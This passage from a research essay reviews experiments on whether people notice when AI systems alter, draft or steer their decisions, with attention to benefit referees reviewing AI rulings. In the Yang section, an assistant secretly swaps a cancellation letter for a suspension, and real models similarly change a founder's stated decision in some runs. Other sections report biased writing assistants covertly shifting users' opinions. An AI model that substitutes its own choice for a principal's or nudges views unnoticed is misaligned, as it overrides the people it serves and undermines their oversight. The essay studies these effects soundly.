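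A missed swap could still lead to bad labels. People who accepted a swapped face often chose that face later, so a worker who has just defended a blunt answer might favor blunt answers in later pairs. Wu's experiment did not establish whether this happens.

### Language models in the same experiment

Developers increasingly use language models instead of people to compare answers, so Wu also tested 15 models by letting each choose an answer and then telling it that it had chosen the other one. When a model's earlier reasoning was still in the conversation, it accepted the false claim 0 to 34 percent of the time, depending on the model. When Wu removed the reasoning and left only the choice, acceptance in some models rose from near zero to over 50 percent. When Wu described the choice correctly but urged the model to reconsider, nearly all of them gave in. A model's agreement with a statement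 about its past choice is therefore weak evidence of what it chose, but a developer can log the choice instead of asking. The models Wu tested, which include GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3, are also well behind those now in use. Whether models can replace human raters depends on how well their ratings match human ones. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing one human rating per item with a model's and checking whether agreement among the raters got appreciably worse. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 95 with the best choice of prompt, and the result depended mainly on the task.

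### A letter that suspended instead of canceling

Nobody appears to have published a replication or detailed critique of Wu's experiment, and no other study seems to have swapped a person's recorded choice inside an AI tool. The closest is an experiment in Yang's *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), in which an AI assistant changed a decision while carrying it out.

Yang had 360 Americans play an investor with $10,000 in a startup. Each worked with an assistant on a letter urging others to invest. Yang had written the assistant's lines in advance. Then the lead investor in the story withdrew money. The participants decided to pull out too, and told the assistant to write a cancellation letter. For 60 of them, it instead wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without telling them about the change. They could send the letter, ask for changes or hold it back.

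Of the 60 people, 45 sent the suspension letter, seven sent a proper cancellation and eight sent nothing. They were no more likely to feel that the assistant had questioned their decision than people whose assistant had done as it was told.

We can't tell how many of the 45 people failed to notice the change, because Yang asked what they wanted only after they had acted. By then, 34 said they wanted a suspension. Those 34 may have read the letter and changed their minds, or missed the change and then inferred from the letter what they had wanted. Yang says the study can't separate these possibilities.

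The other 11 said they still wanted to cancel, so they appear to have missed the substitution, but the comparison group makes even that doubtful. In that group, the assistant wrote the cancellation letter as instructed and 53 of 60 people sent it, yet 26 of the 60 said afterwards that they wanted a suspension. Only seven people had not sent the letter, so at least 19 sent the cancellation they had asked for and then said they wanted a suspension. A mismatch between the letter someone sent and their later answer therefore does not prove that they misread the letter. These mismatches also suggest that many participants were not firmly committed to a decision the story had more or less made for them.

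Still, the assistant's wording largely determined which letter went out, and real models do make this kind of change. In a separate test, Yang had six models discuss a stock market listing with a simulated founder. The founder finally decided to keep the company private and asked for an email telling the board. In 36 of 90 runs, the model's email announced a pause or delay instead.

### Printed ballots with one vote changed

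Voting machines provide a cleaner test of whether people notice altered records, though they don't involve AI. Some machines print a paper ballot from the voter's touchscreen choices, which the voter can check before it is counted. In *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues (2020) set up a mock polling place in two Michigan libraries, where 241 people voted on machines rigged to change one race on every printout.

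Without any prompting, 40 percent of voters looked over the printout and 6.6 percent told a poll worker about an error. In the exit survey, 7.8 percent correctly identified the change. Here, voters keeping quiet about errors they noticed can't explain much of the low reporting rate, because hardly anyone who hadn't reported the error could identify it when asked.

After people had voted, telling them to review the printout raised detection to 14 percent on average. When voters also had a written list of candidates to vote for, 73 percent of those who followed the list reported the problem.

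Kortum, Byrne and colleagues (2022), in *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?*, gave 64 people a list of candidates to vote for, let them keep it, and told them to find any differences between it and the printed ballot. The design implies 224 altered races, of which participants missed three, and they raised one false alarm. They took a little under a minute to check five races and almost four minutes to check 40.

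These participants were comparing two pieces of paper, so the experiment didn't test their memory. But it does show that people can catch almost every change when they know to look for changes and have their original choices in front of them. A referee who had a note of her own ruling and was told to compare it with the file would be in much the same position, at least when checking the outcome.

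## Experiments in which AI drafts or advises and a person approves

Most of the experiments so far relied on tricking participants, but people can also make mistakes without being tricked when they review an AI draft or ask a chatbot for advice. A referee may overlook a statement in the draft that she disagrees with, or not realize that the tool's recommendation has changed her opinion. She may also notice what the tool has done and accept it.

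Influence is unnoticed if a person doesn't realize that AI has changed what she says or thinks, and accepted if she realizes it and goes along with it. The two need different remedies, as missed and unreported swaps do. Recent experiments with members of the public offer evidence about which is more common, but researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from very similar results.

### Editing an AI paragraph until it fits

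In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults for their views on three political propositions each, such as whether the UK should make COVID-19 vaccination compulsory. For each proposition, the writers rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote another paragraph based on the rating, the list or the writer's own paragraph. The writers had to edit the AI paragraph until it reflected their opinion, then choose which of the two paragraphs they would rather use to explain their view to someone.

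This test was unusually favorable to human reviewers because the writers had set down their opinion in three forms a few minutes earlier. A referee checking a draft has usually written nothing of her own to compare it with.

Participants edited only 23 percent of the AI paragraphs, and most of their edits were small. They preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 63 percent of the 4,503 cases, preferred their own in 16 percent, and had no preference in the rest.

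Another 10,017 people then rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written any of them. Röttger and colleagues left out the cases where writers had preferred their own version, since those AI paragraphs would probably never have reached a reader. On scales from 0 to 100, the remaining AI paragraphs made their writers seem 4.5 points more extreme (the paper also gives this as 4.3) and 7.8 points more confident, and readers found them 23.4 points more informative. When asked how far they agreed that it was fine for AI to make their writing clearer, the writers averaged 81 out of 100, but they averaged only 35 for AI making their political stance seem more extreme.

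Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions with the writers' own answers to the same questions and found that the impressions were less accurate with AI than without it. This suggests that the AI didn't make paragraphs more extreme just by conveying strong views that the writers had expressed weakly.

The distortion was larger when the models had less information. Across the 20 qualities that readers scored from 0 to 100, impressions shifted by about 10 points on average when the model was given only the rating or the list of reasons, and by 5 or 6 when it was given the writer's full paragraph. Nevada's tool works from the hearing and the documents, so it has even less information about what the referee thinks. The models in the experiment are from mid-2025, and newer ones may distort less, or differently.

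### Did the writers miss the changes or accept them?

Röttger and colleagues consider two possible explanations for why writers approved paragraphs that distorted their views. One is that the writers didn't notice the distortions or didn't know that AI could cause them. The other is that they accepted some distortion in return for a clearer paragraph.

To find out, the researchers repeated the procedure with 669 new writers. Most had to click through a pop-up notice before editing the AI paragraph and again before choosing between the two versions. One notice warned that AI tends to make people's political opinions seem more extreme and less open to change. Another mentioned only welcome effects, such as clearer writing, and a third mentioned both kinds. None of the notices significantly changed how often writers edited the AI paragraphs or preferred the AI version. Writers who saw no notice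 edited 23.1 percent of the paragraphs and preferred the AI version 57.8 percent of the time. The researchers conclude that ignorance probably isn't the explanation.

The experiment doesn't support a claim that strong. Writers learned from the notice what AI tends to do, but not whether it had done so in the paragraph in front of them, or in which sentence. A writer who believed the warning could still reread the paragraph, see nothing extreme in it and leave it alone without noticing the change.

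She could easily miss the change, because it was small on average. The researchers could measure a shift of 4.5 points because about ten strangers rated each of thousands of paragraphs, whereas she has only her own reading of one. She also knows what she meant, so she may read a strong sentence as the milder point she had in mind.

The notices may also have had an effect that the study was too small to detect. Each warned group had between 154 and 185 writers, with three paragraphs each. Even if we count every paragraph as independent, which overstates the amount of evidence, the study could easily have missed a rise in editing from 23 to 28 percent.

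Röttger and colleagues also point out that when writers preferred the AI paragraph, 52 percent of the time they said it reflected their opinion better than the paragraph they had written themselves. This happened in 1,477 cases, about a third of all 4,503. This answer fits poorly with the idea that writers knowingly accepted an overstatement of their views in exchange for better prose. Writers who had done so would be more likely to praise the prose than to say the paragraph was truer to their opinion.

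The best evidence for a trade-off between preserving writers' stances and producing text they prefer comes from a further experiment with 769 writers, in which the researchers tried to reduce the distortion at its source. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's stance made no significant difference. The researchers then had the model generate several paragraphs, and software trained on the earlier ratings picked the one it predicted would come closest to the stance of the writer's own text. This cut the shift toward extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4, but the share of the time that writers preferred the AI version also fell, from 58.9 percent to 48.8 percent. The selected paragraphs had also lost some of the clarity and confidence that writers like.

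When a paragraph becomes more faithful to the writer's views, it loses some clarity and confidence. But writers may have been drawn to those qualities without noticing the extremity that came with them.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by showing writers the actual change in their paragraphs. The researchers could tell a writer that readers placed her paragraph at 80 while she had placed herself at 70, mark the sentence most responsible for the difference, and ask whether she wanted to keep it. Keeping it would mean she accepted the influence, while changing it would suggest she had missed it the first time. Until someone tries this, it seems fair to say that the writers accepted a general risk of distortion, but their low tolerance for seeming more extreme suggests that many would have objected to the particular distortions in their own paragraphs if they had seen them.

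They also had little reason to check the paragraphs carefully, because nobody was going to publish them under their names. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that people with more at stake might check more carefully.

### Who supplied the idea, a week later

People who know that AI wrote a sentence may soon forget that it did. Zindulka and colleagues tested this with 184 people in the US and the UK. Each participant had to provide five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the sea, and then a sentence about each idea. They came up with half of the ideas and wrote half of the sentences on their own, and pasted in the rest from a chatbot. About a week later, they saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 they had never seen. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether the idea had been their own or had come with AI support, and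 then did the same for the wording.

The table gives the share of correct answers, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model. The odds columns compare each combination with working alone throughout.

| Idea | Sentence | Idea's source correct | Odds | Sentence's source correct | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 92.4% | 1 | 91.5% | 1 |
| AI | Own | 37.7% | 0.05 | 79.0% | 0.35 |
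| Own | AI | 64.0% | 0.14 | 80.0% | 0.37 |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 0.3 | 89.2% | 0.8 |

Odds are the number of right answers for every wrong one. At 92.4 percent accuracy, people gave about 12 right answers for each wrong one, and at 37.7 percent they gave about 0.6, so the odds fell by 95 percent. Odds can make a modest change sound dramatic. People who wrote up the AI's idea in their own words had 65 percent lower odds of remembering that the words were theirs, which corresponds to a drop in accuracy from 91.5 to 79.0 percent.

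The 37.7 percent score is below the 50 percent expected from guessing. When the AI had supplied the idea and the participant had written the sentence, the participant usually claimed the idea as well. Participants also often made the reverse error, crediting the AI with their own idea 36 percent of the time when the AI had written it up.

Participants could see the sentence during the test but not the original idea, so they may have assumed that both came from the same source. This shortcut would produce right answers when they did and wrong answers otherwise, which is the pattern in the table. The good score for work done entirely with AI may therefore reflect the shortcut as much as memory. In a further model that tries to separate remembering from guessing, participants remembered the source of an estimated 39 percent of the ideas they recognized and 62 percent of the sentences.

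When participants wrote up AI ideas themselves, they were no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. They rated their confidence at 80 out of 100 on average, only about five points lower than for work they did entirely alone.

Nevada's referee has a fair chance of remembering later that a sentence came from the tool if she left it untouched. But if she rewrote the tool's point in her own words, as a conscientious reviewer might, she may well remember the point as hers. She would not be lying if she said so, but the court could infer very little from her confidence.

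The experiment differs from her situation in ways that could make her task easier or harder than the participants' was. A referee has a real case to remember instead of 40 quick ideas about other people's problems. But participants could only delete words from the chatbot's text, not add their own, so no sentence in the experiment mixed the person's words with the tool's. They also had no chat history to consult, whereas an office that keeps every version of a draft wouldn't need to rely on anyone's memory.

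### Suggestions that shift opinions

The writers in Röttger and colleagues' study stated their opinions before seeing the AI's version, but the researchers did not test whether those opinions then changed. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) tested for such changes in two experiments with 2,582 people, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*.

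In the first experiment described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing in education. Some used an autocomplete tool that the researchers had set to favor testing. As they typed, it offered phrases of about 24 words, which they could insert by pressing tab. Others wrote without help, and a third group read the tool's arguments as a list before they started.

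On a five-point scale, the people with autocomplete were nearly half a point closer to the tool's position than those who wrote without help. The list of arguments had a weaker effect, so the information alone can't explain the result. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30 percent of users who inserted none of the suggestions. These users chose to ignore the tool, so they may already have differed from the others. But people who turn down arguments for testing are presumably not its keenest supporters, so an existing difference is less likely to explain the shift.

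The second experiment dealt with this problem by recording the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Opinions again moved toward the tool's position, while the control group's didn't change. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, and those with an opinionated assistant also moved toward its view. Four researchers worked on both papers, so this isn't an independent replication.

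Most participants seemed unaware of this. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced". Dolan adds that most denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking or arguments.

Both answers are weaker evidence than they appear. A person can find a one-sided argument reasonable because she agrees with it, and people whom the tool had just persuaded would agree with it more. The average shift of half a point could have come entirely from a minority of participants who each moved a point or more, and the rest could truthfully have said that the tool hadn't influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment had the same weakness. The earlier measurements in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' second experiment make it possible to check how far each person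 moved, although a person's answers can also change over several weeks for unrelated reasons.

Still, three quarters of participants called the suggestions balanced, even though the experimenters had deliberately made them one-sided. Many participants probably missed the bias, and a fair number probably also missed its effect on them.

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some people about the tool's bias before they wrote and others straight afterwards. Opinions shifted just as much as they did without a warning, though the researchers had expected one to help. "Nothing helped," co-author Mor Naaman says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

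After warnings failed to change what people did, Röttger and colleagues concluded that people knowingly accept AI's influence. Williams-Ceci and colleagues, whose warnings didn't change what people thought, treat the influence as something people don't notice. A failed warning alone doesn't establish either conclusion, because people who have accepted the influence will ignore a warning, and people who can't see the influence in a particular sentence won't know what to do about it. The vague warnings in the lineup experiments had the same problem. Williams-Ceci now wonders whether a warning has to appear beside the biased suggestion as the person reads it.

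It isn't clear why writing with the tool changes people's minds. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or find the tool's arguments easier to recall. The second resembles what seems to happen after a missed swap, when people come to prefer a face they have just explained choosing. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) describe how writers with an AI assistant evaluate and build on its suggestions instead of searching their memory for something to say. A referee who starts from a draft might likewise spend her effort on the tool's reasons and never think of the ones it left out.

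The researchers measured opinions only shortly after the writing, so how long the shift lasts is also unknown. A referee would see the tool's recommendations every day. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024) reports that people who interact repeatedly with a biased AI system become more biased themselves, so repeated exposure may well increase the shift.

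As a precaution, Naaman writes down some thoughts before asking AI for help, which is sensible and leaves a record. Röttger and colleagues' writers had all done the same, but they still approved most of the AI's paragraphs unchanged. An office that has referees note their view before opening the draft would also need a person or software to compare the notes with the draft.

### Following wrong answers

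*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used seven questions with correct answers. Political opinions have none, so nobody can say that the writers were wrong to change their minds. The seven questions came from a type of test in which a wrong answer comes to mind before the right one. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

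Across three experiments, 1,372 people answered these questions, and most of them could consult a chatbot on the screen. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. In the first experiment, people consulted it on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed its answer 92.7 percent of the time if it was right and 79.8 percent of the time if it was wrong.

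People without the chatbot answered 45.8 percent of the questions correctly. Those who had it scored 71.0 percent when it was right and 31.5 percent when it was wrong. Although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, people who had it rated their confidence at 77 percent on average, compared with 65 percent for people working alone. The chatbot users' confidence did not fall significantly as the number of wrong answers rose.

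In the second experiment, some people had only 30 seconds per question. In the third, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and found out after each question whether they had got it right.

| Experiment and group | Followed right answers | Overruled wrong answers | Correct without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, with chatbot | 92.7% | 20.2% | 45.8% (separate group) |
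| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 25.4% | 46.9% |
| Second, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 27.7% | 32.6% |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 20.0% | 42.4% |
| Third, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 42.3% | 64.2% |

Payment and feedback more than doubled the rate at which people overruled wrong answers, and people also followed right answers slightly more often. So they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. If an overruled wrong answer counts as a hit and an overruled right answer as a false alarm, the formulas used earlier for referees give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.3 without payment and feedback and 1.2 with them. The criticism in Marchant and colleagues' waiting room had no such benefit.

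The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. People would quickly have learned from the feedback that this chatbot was often wrong. A referee rarely gets such feedback, because months may pass before a higher body reverses one of her rulings, and most rulings never reach one. Even the people who got both payment and feedback answered only 45.5 percent of the questions correctly when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2 percent when they had no chatbot.

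The effect of the time limit is less clear. In the table, people under time pressure overruled wrong answers about as often as everyone else. But a separate analysis in the same paper, which pools the experiments, implies that they followed 80 percent of wrong answers, which would mean they overruled less often. Shaw and Nave conclude that time pressure increases uncritical reliance. Either way, overruling helped people less when they were in a hurry. In the pooled analysis, they rejected the chatbot's wrong answer and found the right one only 6.2 percent of the time. They rejected it and still got the question wrong 13.8 percent of the time, perhaps in some cases because they ran out of time.

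In the pooled figures, people followed 73.2 percent of the AI's wrong answers and overruled 26.8 percent. The overruled share includes the 19.7 percent that they replaced with a correct answer and the 7.1 percent that they replaced with another wrong one.

Shaw and Nave call the habit of adopting AI answers with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender", and they suggest that people may not know when or why they have deferred. Their experiments didn't measure this. Participants opened a chat window, asked a question and typed in an answer, so they almost certainly knew when they were using the chatbot's answer. They failed to notice that it was wrong. The experiments therefore show whether people notice that an answer is "wrong", not whether they notice that it is "not mine". Participants' extra confidence doesn't change this, since a person can be sure of an answer because she knows it came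 from a source she trusts.

The 79.8 percent figure also overstates the chatbot's harm. Its wrong answers were ones people tend to think of themselves, so many who followed it would have made the same mistake alone. People consulted it on 52.8 percent of questions, and its wrong answers lowered accuracy across all questions by 14.3 percentage points. If it affected only the people who consulted it, it turned a right answer into a wrong one in about 27 percent of consultations (14.3 ÷ 52.8).

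### When following the AI is reasonable

Relying on a tool is reasonable if you have good grounds to think that it does better than you would, or that checking it would be more trouble than its mistakes. By the first test, many of Shaw and Nave's participants behaved sensibly, because they would have got fewer than half of the questions right alone and had no reason to suspect that someone had told the chatbot to give wrong answers. In the first experiment, participants with the chatbot had an average accuracy of about 51 percent across the questions on which it was right and wrong, compared with 45.8 percent for people working alone. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be the best choice.

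The participants did worse by the second test. Checking whether a ball costs 5 cents or 10 takes a few seconds of arithmetic, and the results from people given payment and feedback showed that many of the wrong answers could be caught. Participants who scored higher on a short reasoning test followed fewer wrong answers, and those who said they trusted AI more followed more. Some of the reliance therefore reflected general trust in AI more than judgment about the particular answer.

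An overseer has to meet a stricter standard than someone who just wants the right answer. If a tool is right more often than she is, signing everything may give better results than deciding every case herself, but then her review adds nothing. Let p be the share of the tool's outputs that are right, w the share of wrong outputs that she overrules and r the share of right outputs that she overrules. If she always replaces a wrong output with a right one, and spoils every right output that she overrules, then

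accuracy after review = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)w

Review improves on the tool only if w ÷ r is greater than p ÷ (1 − p). In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, w was 20.2 percent and r was 7.3 percent. At those rates, review would improve results if the tool was right less than about 73 percent of the time and worsen them if it was right more often. With payment and feedback, that threshold rises to about 84 percent.

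If Nevada's tool gets nine rulings in ten right, as the contract with Google requires, reviewers who overruled it at the rates in the first experiment would reduce its accuracy from 90 to about 85 percent. Reviewers who overruled it at the rates of participants given payment and feedback would reduce it to about 87 percent. These figures are illustrative, because people would probably overrule a reliable tool less often, and a benefit appeal is very different from a riddle. A referee who knows the law and attended the hearing should be better at spotting bad drafts. But to improve on a tool that is 90 percent accurate, she would have to be more than nine times as likely to overrule a wrong ruling as a right one.

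## Experiments with trained professionals

The participants in the experiments so far were shoppers, students, voters and paid online volunteers. A benefits referee, by contrast, has training, has decided hundreds of similar cases, and could be held accountable for a bad ruling. To find out whether any of this helps, researchers would have to alter decisions that professionals had made in their own work and count how many alterations the professionals caught.

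Hardly any swap experiments seem to have tested trained professionals. The one clear candidate is *Choice Blindness in a Military Setting* (*Human Factors*, April 2026), which examined the effect "in applied military contexts". Its public listing gives that aim, but not who took part, what they were choosing or how many changes they caught, so it doesn't yet give a detection rate for professionals. There seem to be no swap experiments on doctors, judges, police officers, auditors, intelligence analysts or forensic examiners, although an obscure one may exist. Neither McLaughlin and Somerville's pension investors nor the passers-by who served as eyewitnesses in *This is the person you selected* (2014) were making decisions as part of their job.

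All the other evidence on professionals is indirect. It comes from people who saw their own earlier decisions presented as a machine's advice, who decided the same case more than once, or who received wrong advice from an AI system.

### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

Westin (2017), in *Strategic Conformance*, presented professionals with their own decisions as if a machine had made them. The participants were sixteen air traffic controllers from Shannon in Ireland, three of whom were finishing their training. In the first week, they worked through short simulated traffic scenarios, each with one pair of aircraft on course to pass too close to each other. Three weeks later, they faced the same conflicts with what they believed was an automated assistant, which suggested a new heading or speed for one of the aircraft. Half of the suggestions replayed the controller's own solution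 from the first week, and the other half replayed a colleague's different but workable solution.

The controllers accepted 75.0 percent of their own solutions and 56.6 percent of their colleagues'. They also responded about a second faster to their own (4.9 seconds against 5.9). TU Delft's *Studying factors underlying automation acceptance* reports that controllers rejected 61 of the 256 replays of their own work, or 23.8 percent. They neither accepted nor rejected the remaining three, presumably because they let the 15-second time limit pass.

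Westin had rotated the scenarios and renamed the entry and exit points to prevent recognition, and the controllers said afterwards that they hadn't recognized the replays. The disguise weakens their reports as evidence that they had forgotten the originals. Because the controllers could rely little on memory, the experiment tests whether they can tell their own solutions from a colleague's by professional judgment alone.

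The professionals distinguished colleagues' solutions from their own only slightly better than chance. If rejecting a colleague's solution counts as a hit and rejecting one's own as a false alarm, the rates are 43.4 and 25.0 percent, including the few that timed out. The formulas used earlier for referees then give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.5. Students in Marchant and colleagues' waiting-room experiment scored more than 1.1 with strangers' faces, but they could try to remember which face they had picked. A professional who has forgotten a case and instead asks "is this what I would do?" will let many substitutions through and reject a good deal of her own work.

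Westin's controllers weren't looking for substitutions, though. Nobody asked them whether a solution was their own, and accepting a colleague's solution wasn't a mistake, because it kept the aircraft apart.

The controllers accepted 74.6 percent of suggestions in crowded airspace and 57.0 percent in quieter scenarios. They also rated how far they agreed with each suggestion. The gap between their ratings of their own solutions and of their colleagues' was 0.61 standard deviations in the quieter scenarios and 0.33 in the crowded ones. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.095), but Westin plausibly suggests that controllers under time pressure didn't fully evaluate what was on the screen.

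Westin compared two ways for controllers to review suggestions. In one, a suggestion took effect only if the controller approved it within 15 seconds. In the other, it took effect unless the controller vetoed it. Westin detected no difference between the two, even though only the first guarantees a human in the loop. This may be because controllers nearly always answered before the time ran out, so in practice they did the same thing under both arrangements. An agency that replaced a veto with a required signature might likewise change little if its staff already click a button on every case.

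### Experts who disagree with themselves

TU Delft suggests two possible reasons why controllers would reject a quarter of their own solutions: they may solve the same conflict differently from one day to the next, or they may resist advice from any source. Westin, Borst and Hilburn followed this up with 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*.

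The five experienced controllers received some suggestions that supposedly came from a human controller and others that supposedly came from automation. They spoke more favorably of the human in a questionnaire, but didn't treat the two kinds of suggestion differently in the simulator. Five people are too few to settle much. Whether a solution was the controller's own or a colleague's also made only a small difference in the follow-up, so the 18-percentage-point gap in the first experiment may be too high.

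The results on consistency are more informative. All 14 controllers solved the same conflict four times without assistance, with other scenarios in between so that they wouldn't recognize it. Ten solved it the same way every time if their solutions are described broadly, but only three turned the same aircraft to the right all four times. In the thesis, Westin reports that controllers were consistent about choices such as whether to send one aircraft in front of or behind the other, but not about which way to turn it or by how many degrees.

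If referees are similar, one who heard the warehouse worker's case twice would probably decide it the same way both times, but might well describe the employer's evidence differently. So even if she had forgotten the case, a changed outcome might look wrong to her, but she could easily accept a reworded finding as her own.

Experts can be inconsistent even on the main question. The radiologist Henry Garland found decades ago that experienced colleagues missed 30 percent of the chest X-rays that showed disease, and disagreed with their own earlier readings 20 percent of the time. Modern equipment and training may have lowered these rates, which surely also depend on how hard the images are to read.

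Inconsistency limits how well anyone can spot an altered decision by deciding the case again. Let s be the chance that a reviewer reaches a different yes-or-no decision the second time, and a the share of records that someone has altered. If she remembers nothing and objects whenever her new decision differs from the record, then

share of her objections that are justified = a(1 − s) ÷ [a(1 − s) + (1 − a)s]

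With s at 20 percent, she would object to 80 percent of the altered records, which sounds excellent. But she would also object to 20 percent of the records that nobody had touched. If software alters one record in a hundred, only about 4 percent of her objections would be justified. (If it alters one in five, as in the face experiment, half of them would be.)

A professional who remembered her decision would notice that an AI had replaced it, but remembering the case might not be enough. In one small experiment, radiologists judged the position of a central venous catheter, a tube placed in a large vein, and later saw 20 of the images again among new ones. They were no more consistent on the images they recognized than on the ones they didn't, and if anything slightly less.

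*Radiologists' memory as a data protection risk* describes a procedure that researchers could adapt to fill the gap. Radiologists complete a structured report on each of ten chest X-rays, unaware that a memory test will follow. At least 24 hours later, they look at 12 X-rays and say which patients they remember. Researchers could then alter some of the findings in the reports, ask the radiologists to check their own reports, and have them read the X-rays afresh. That would show whether a radiologist who missed an alteration had forgotten the patient, forgotten the finding, or come to agree with the altered version.

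### Physicians and a meaningless label

Studies of wrong advice test whether professionals notice that an AI system is mistaken, not whether they notice that it has substituted its judgment for theirs. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* with people who said they worked as doctors, most commonly in general medicine.

In the first experiment, 105 physicians with an average of 13 years' experience imagined that they were treating a rare disease with a drug still in development. They saw 60 fictitious patients one at a time. An AI system had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately found out whether the patient had recovered.

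Patients had a 70 percent chance of recovery with the drug and a 20 percent chance without it, whatever their label, so the best policy was to treat everyone. The physicians treated 89.3 percent of the "highly sensitive" patients but only 55.7 percent of the others. If they had treated both groups at the higher rate, about five more of each physician's 60 patients would have recovered.

At the end, they rated how well the drug worked in each group, from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both, because the drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points. Their average rating was 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others.

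In the second experiment, 118 physicians used a drug that did nothing. Patients had a 70 percent chance of recovery with or without it, so the correct effectiveness rating was 0. The physicians gave the drug to 78.3 percent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 36.8 percent of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2, respectively.

The physicians' small samples explain a little of this. A physician who treated the "less sensitive" group at the average rate had about 11 treated patients to compare with 19 untreated ones, and a useless drug will sometimes look good in samples that small. Because the scale stopped at 0, chance could only push the average rating up. By a rough calculation, though, it would bring the average for careful, unbiased judges to about 7, not 47.

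The AI system did not cause all of the remainder. People often credit a useless treatment when most patients get better anyway, and Vinas and colleagues expected that here. The labels accounted for the difference of about 20 points between the two groups. Every physician saw labels, so the experiments can't show how much better physicians would have judged the drug without them, or whether a label from a colleague or a blood test would have misled them just as much.

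After treating all 60 patients, the physicians in the first experiment rated the reliability of the AI classification at 3.65 out of 5 on average. Physicians who had recognized the problem with the labels and followed them anyway would be unlikely to rate them so highly. Most of the influence therefore seems to have been unnoticed rather than knowingly accepted, while Röttger and colleagues concluded the opposite about the people who approved AI paragraphs.

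Seeing an outcome after every patient didn't help the physicians, although payment and feedback had helped Shaw and Nave's participants. Those participants learned after each question whether their answer was right, whereas a single patient's recovery doesn't reveal whether a label was wrong. To learn that, a physician had to track four recovery rates at once, for treated and untreated patients under each label. Her own decisions made this harder. In the first experiment, a physician who treated "highly sensitive" patients at the average rate left only about three of them untreated, too few to learn much from.

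Vinas and Matute had worked on an earlier version with anonymous internet users, and the results were much the same. Being a doctor therefore gave no obvious protection, although the earlier version didn't describe the classification as coming from AI. Because the disease was invented, the doctors could use almost none of their medical knowledge. The experiments test how well physicians learn from outcomes, and provide little evidence about whether a cardiologist would catch a wrong recommendation about a heart patient.

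### Cadets and misidentified aircraft

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) report more encouraging results. They tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public in nine countries, all aged 25 or under, who had attended university.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They had 7 or 10 seconds. They gave an answer, saw a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their minds. Chance determined whether the recommendation was right. To measure automation bias, Kahn and colleagues used only the easier rounds, in which the picture contained enough detail to identify the aircraft.

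Everyone answered first without AI advice. When the advice they then received was wrong, the cadets switched to the wrong answer 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. These rates directly measure how much the advice harmed their unaided work.

The task had only two possible answers, so wrong advice could mislead only people whose first answer was right. In five practice rounds, the cadets identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly and the public 52 percent, barely above chance. If those scores carried over to the main task, wrong advice overturned roughly 11 percent of the cadets' right answers and 35 percent of the public's.

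The paper also gives much lower rates of 3.9 and 9.0 percent for following wrong advice, and reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45 percent of the time. These percentages are hard to interpret because they seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 524 rounds with AI advice, right or wrong, which is close to the paper's total of 516. A cadet who kept a right answer after the AI confirmed it would then count as having rejected the advice, so the 45 percent figure doesn't establish that cadets are stubborn about good advice.

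The comparison between cadets and civilians also has weaknesses. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI had become far more familiar. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, and those who did earned extra course credit. The cadets knew more about AI and were more likely to study science or engineering. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference but accept that they can't prove it. The cadets are also trainees who haven't yet spent years approving a system's recommendations.

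### Effect sizes

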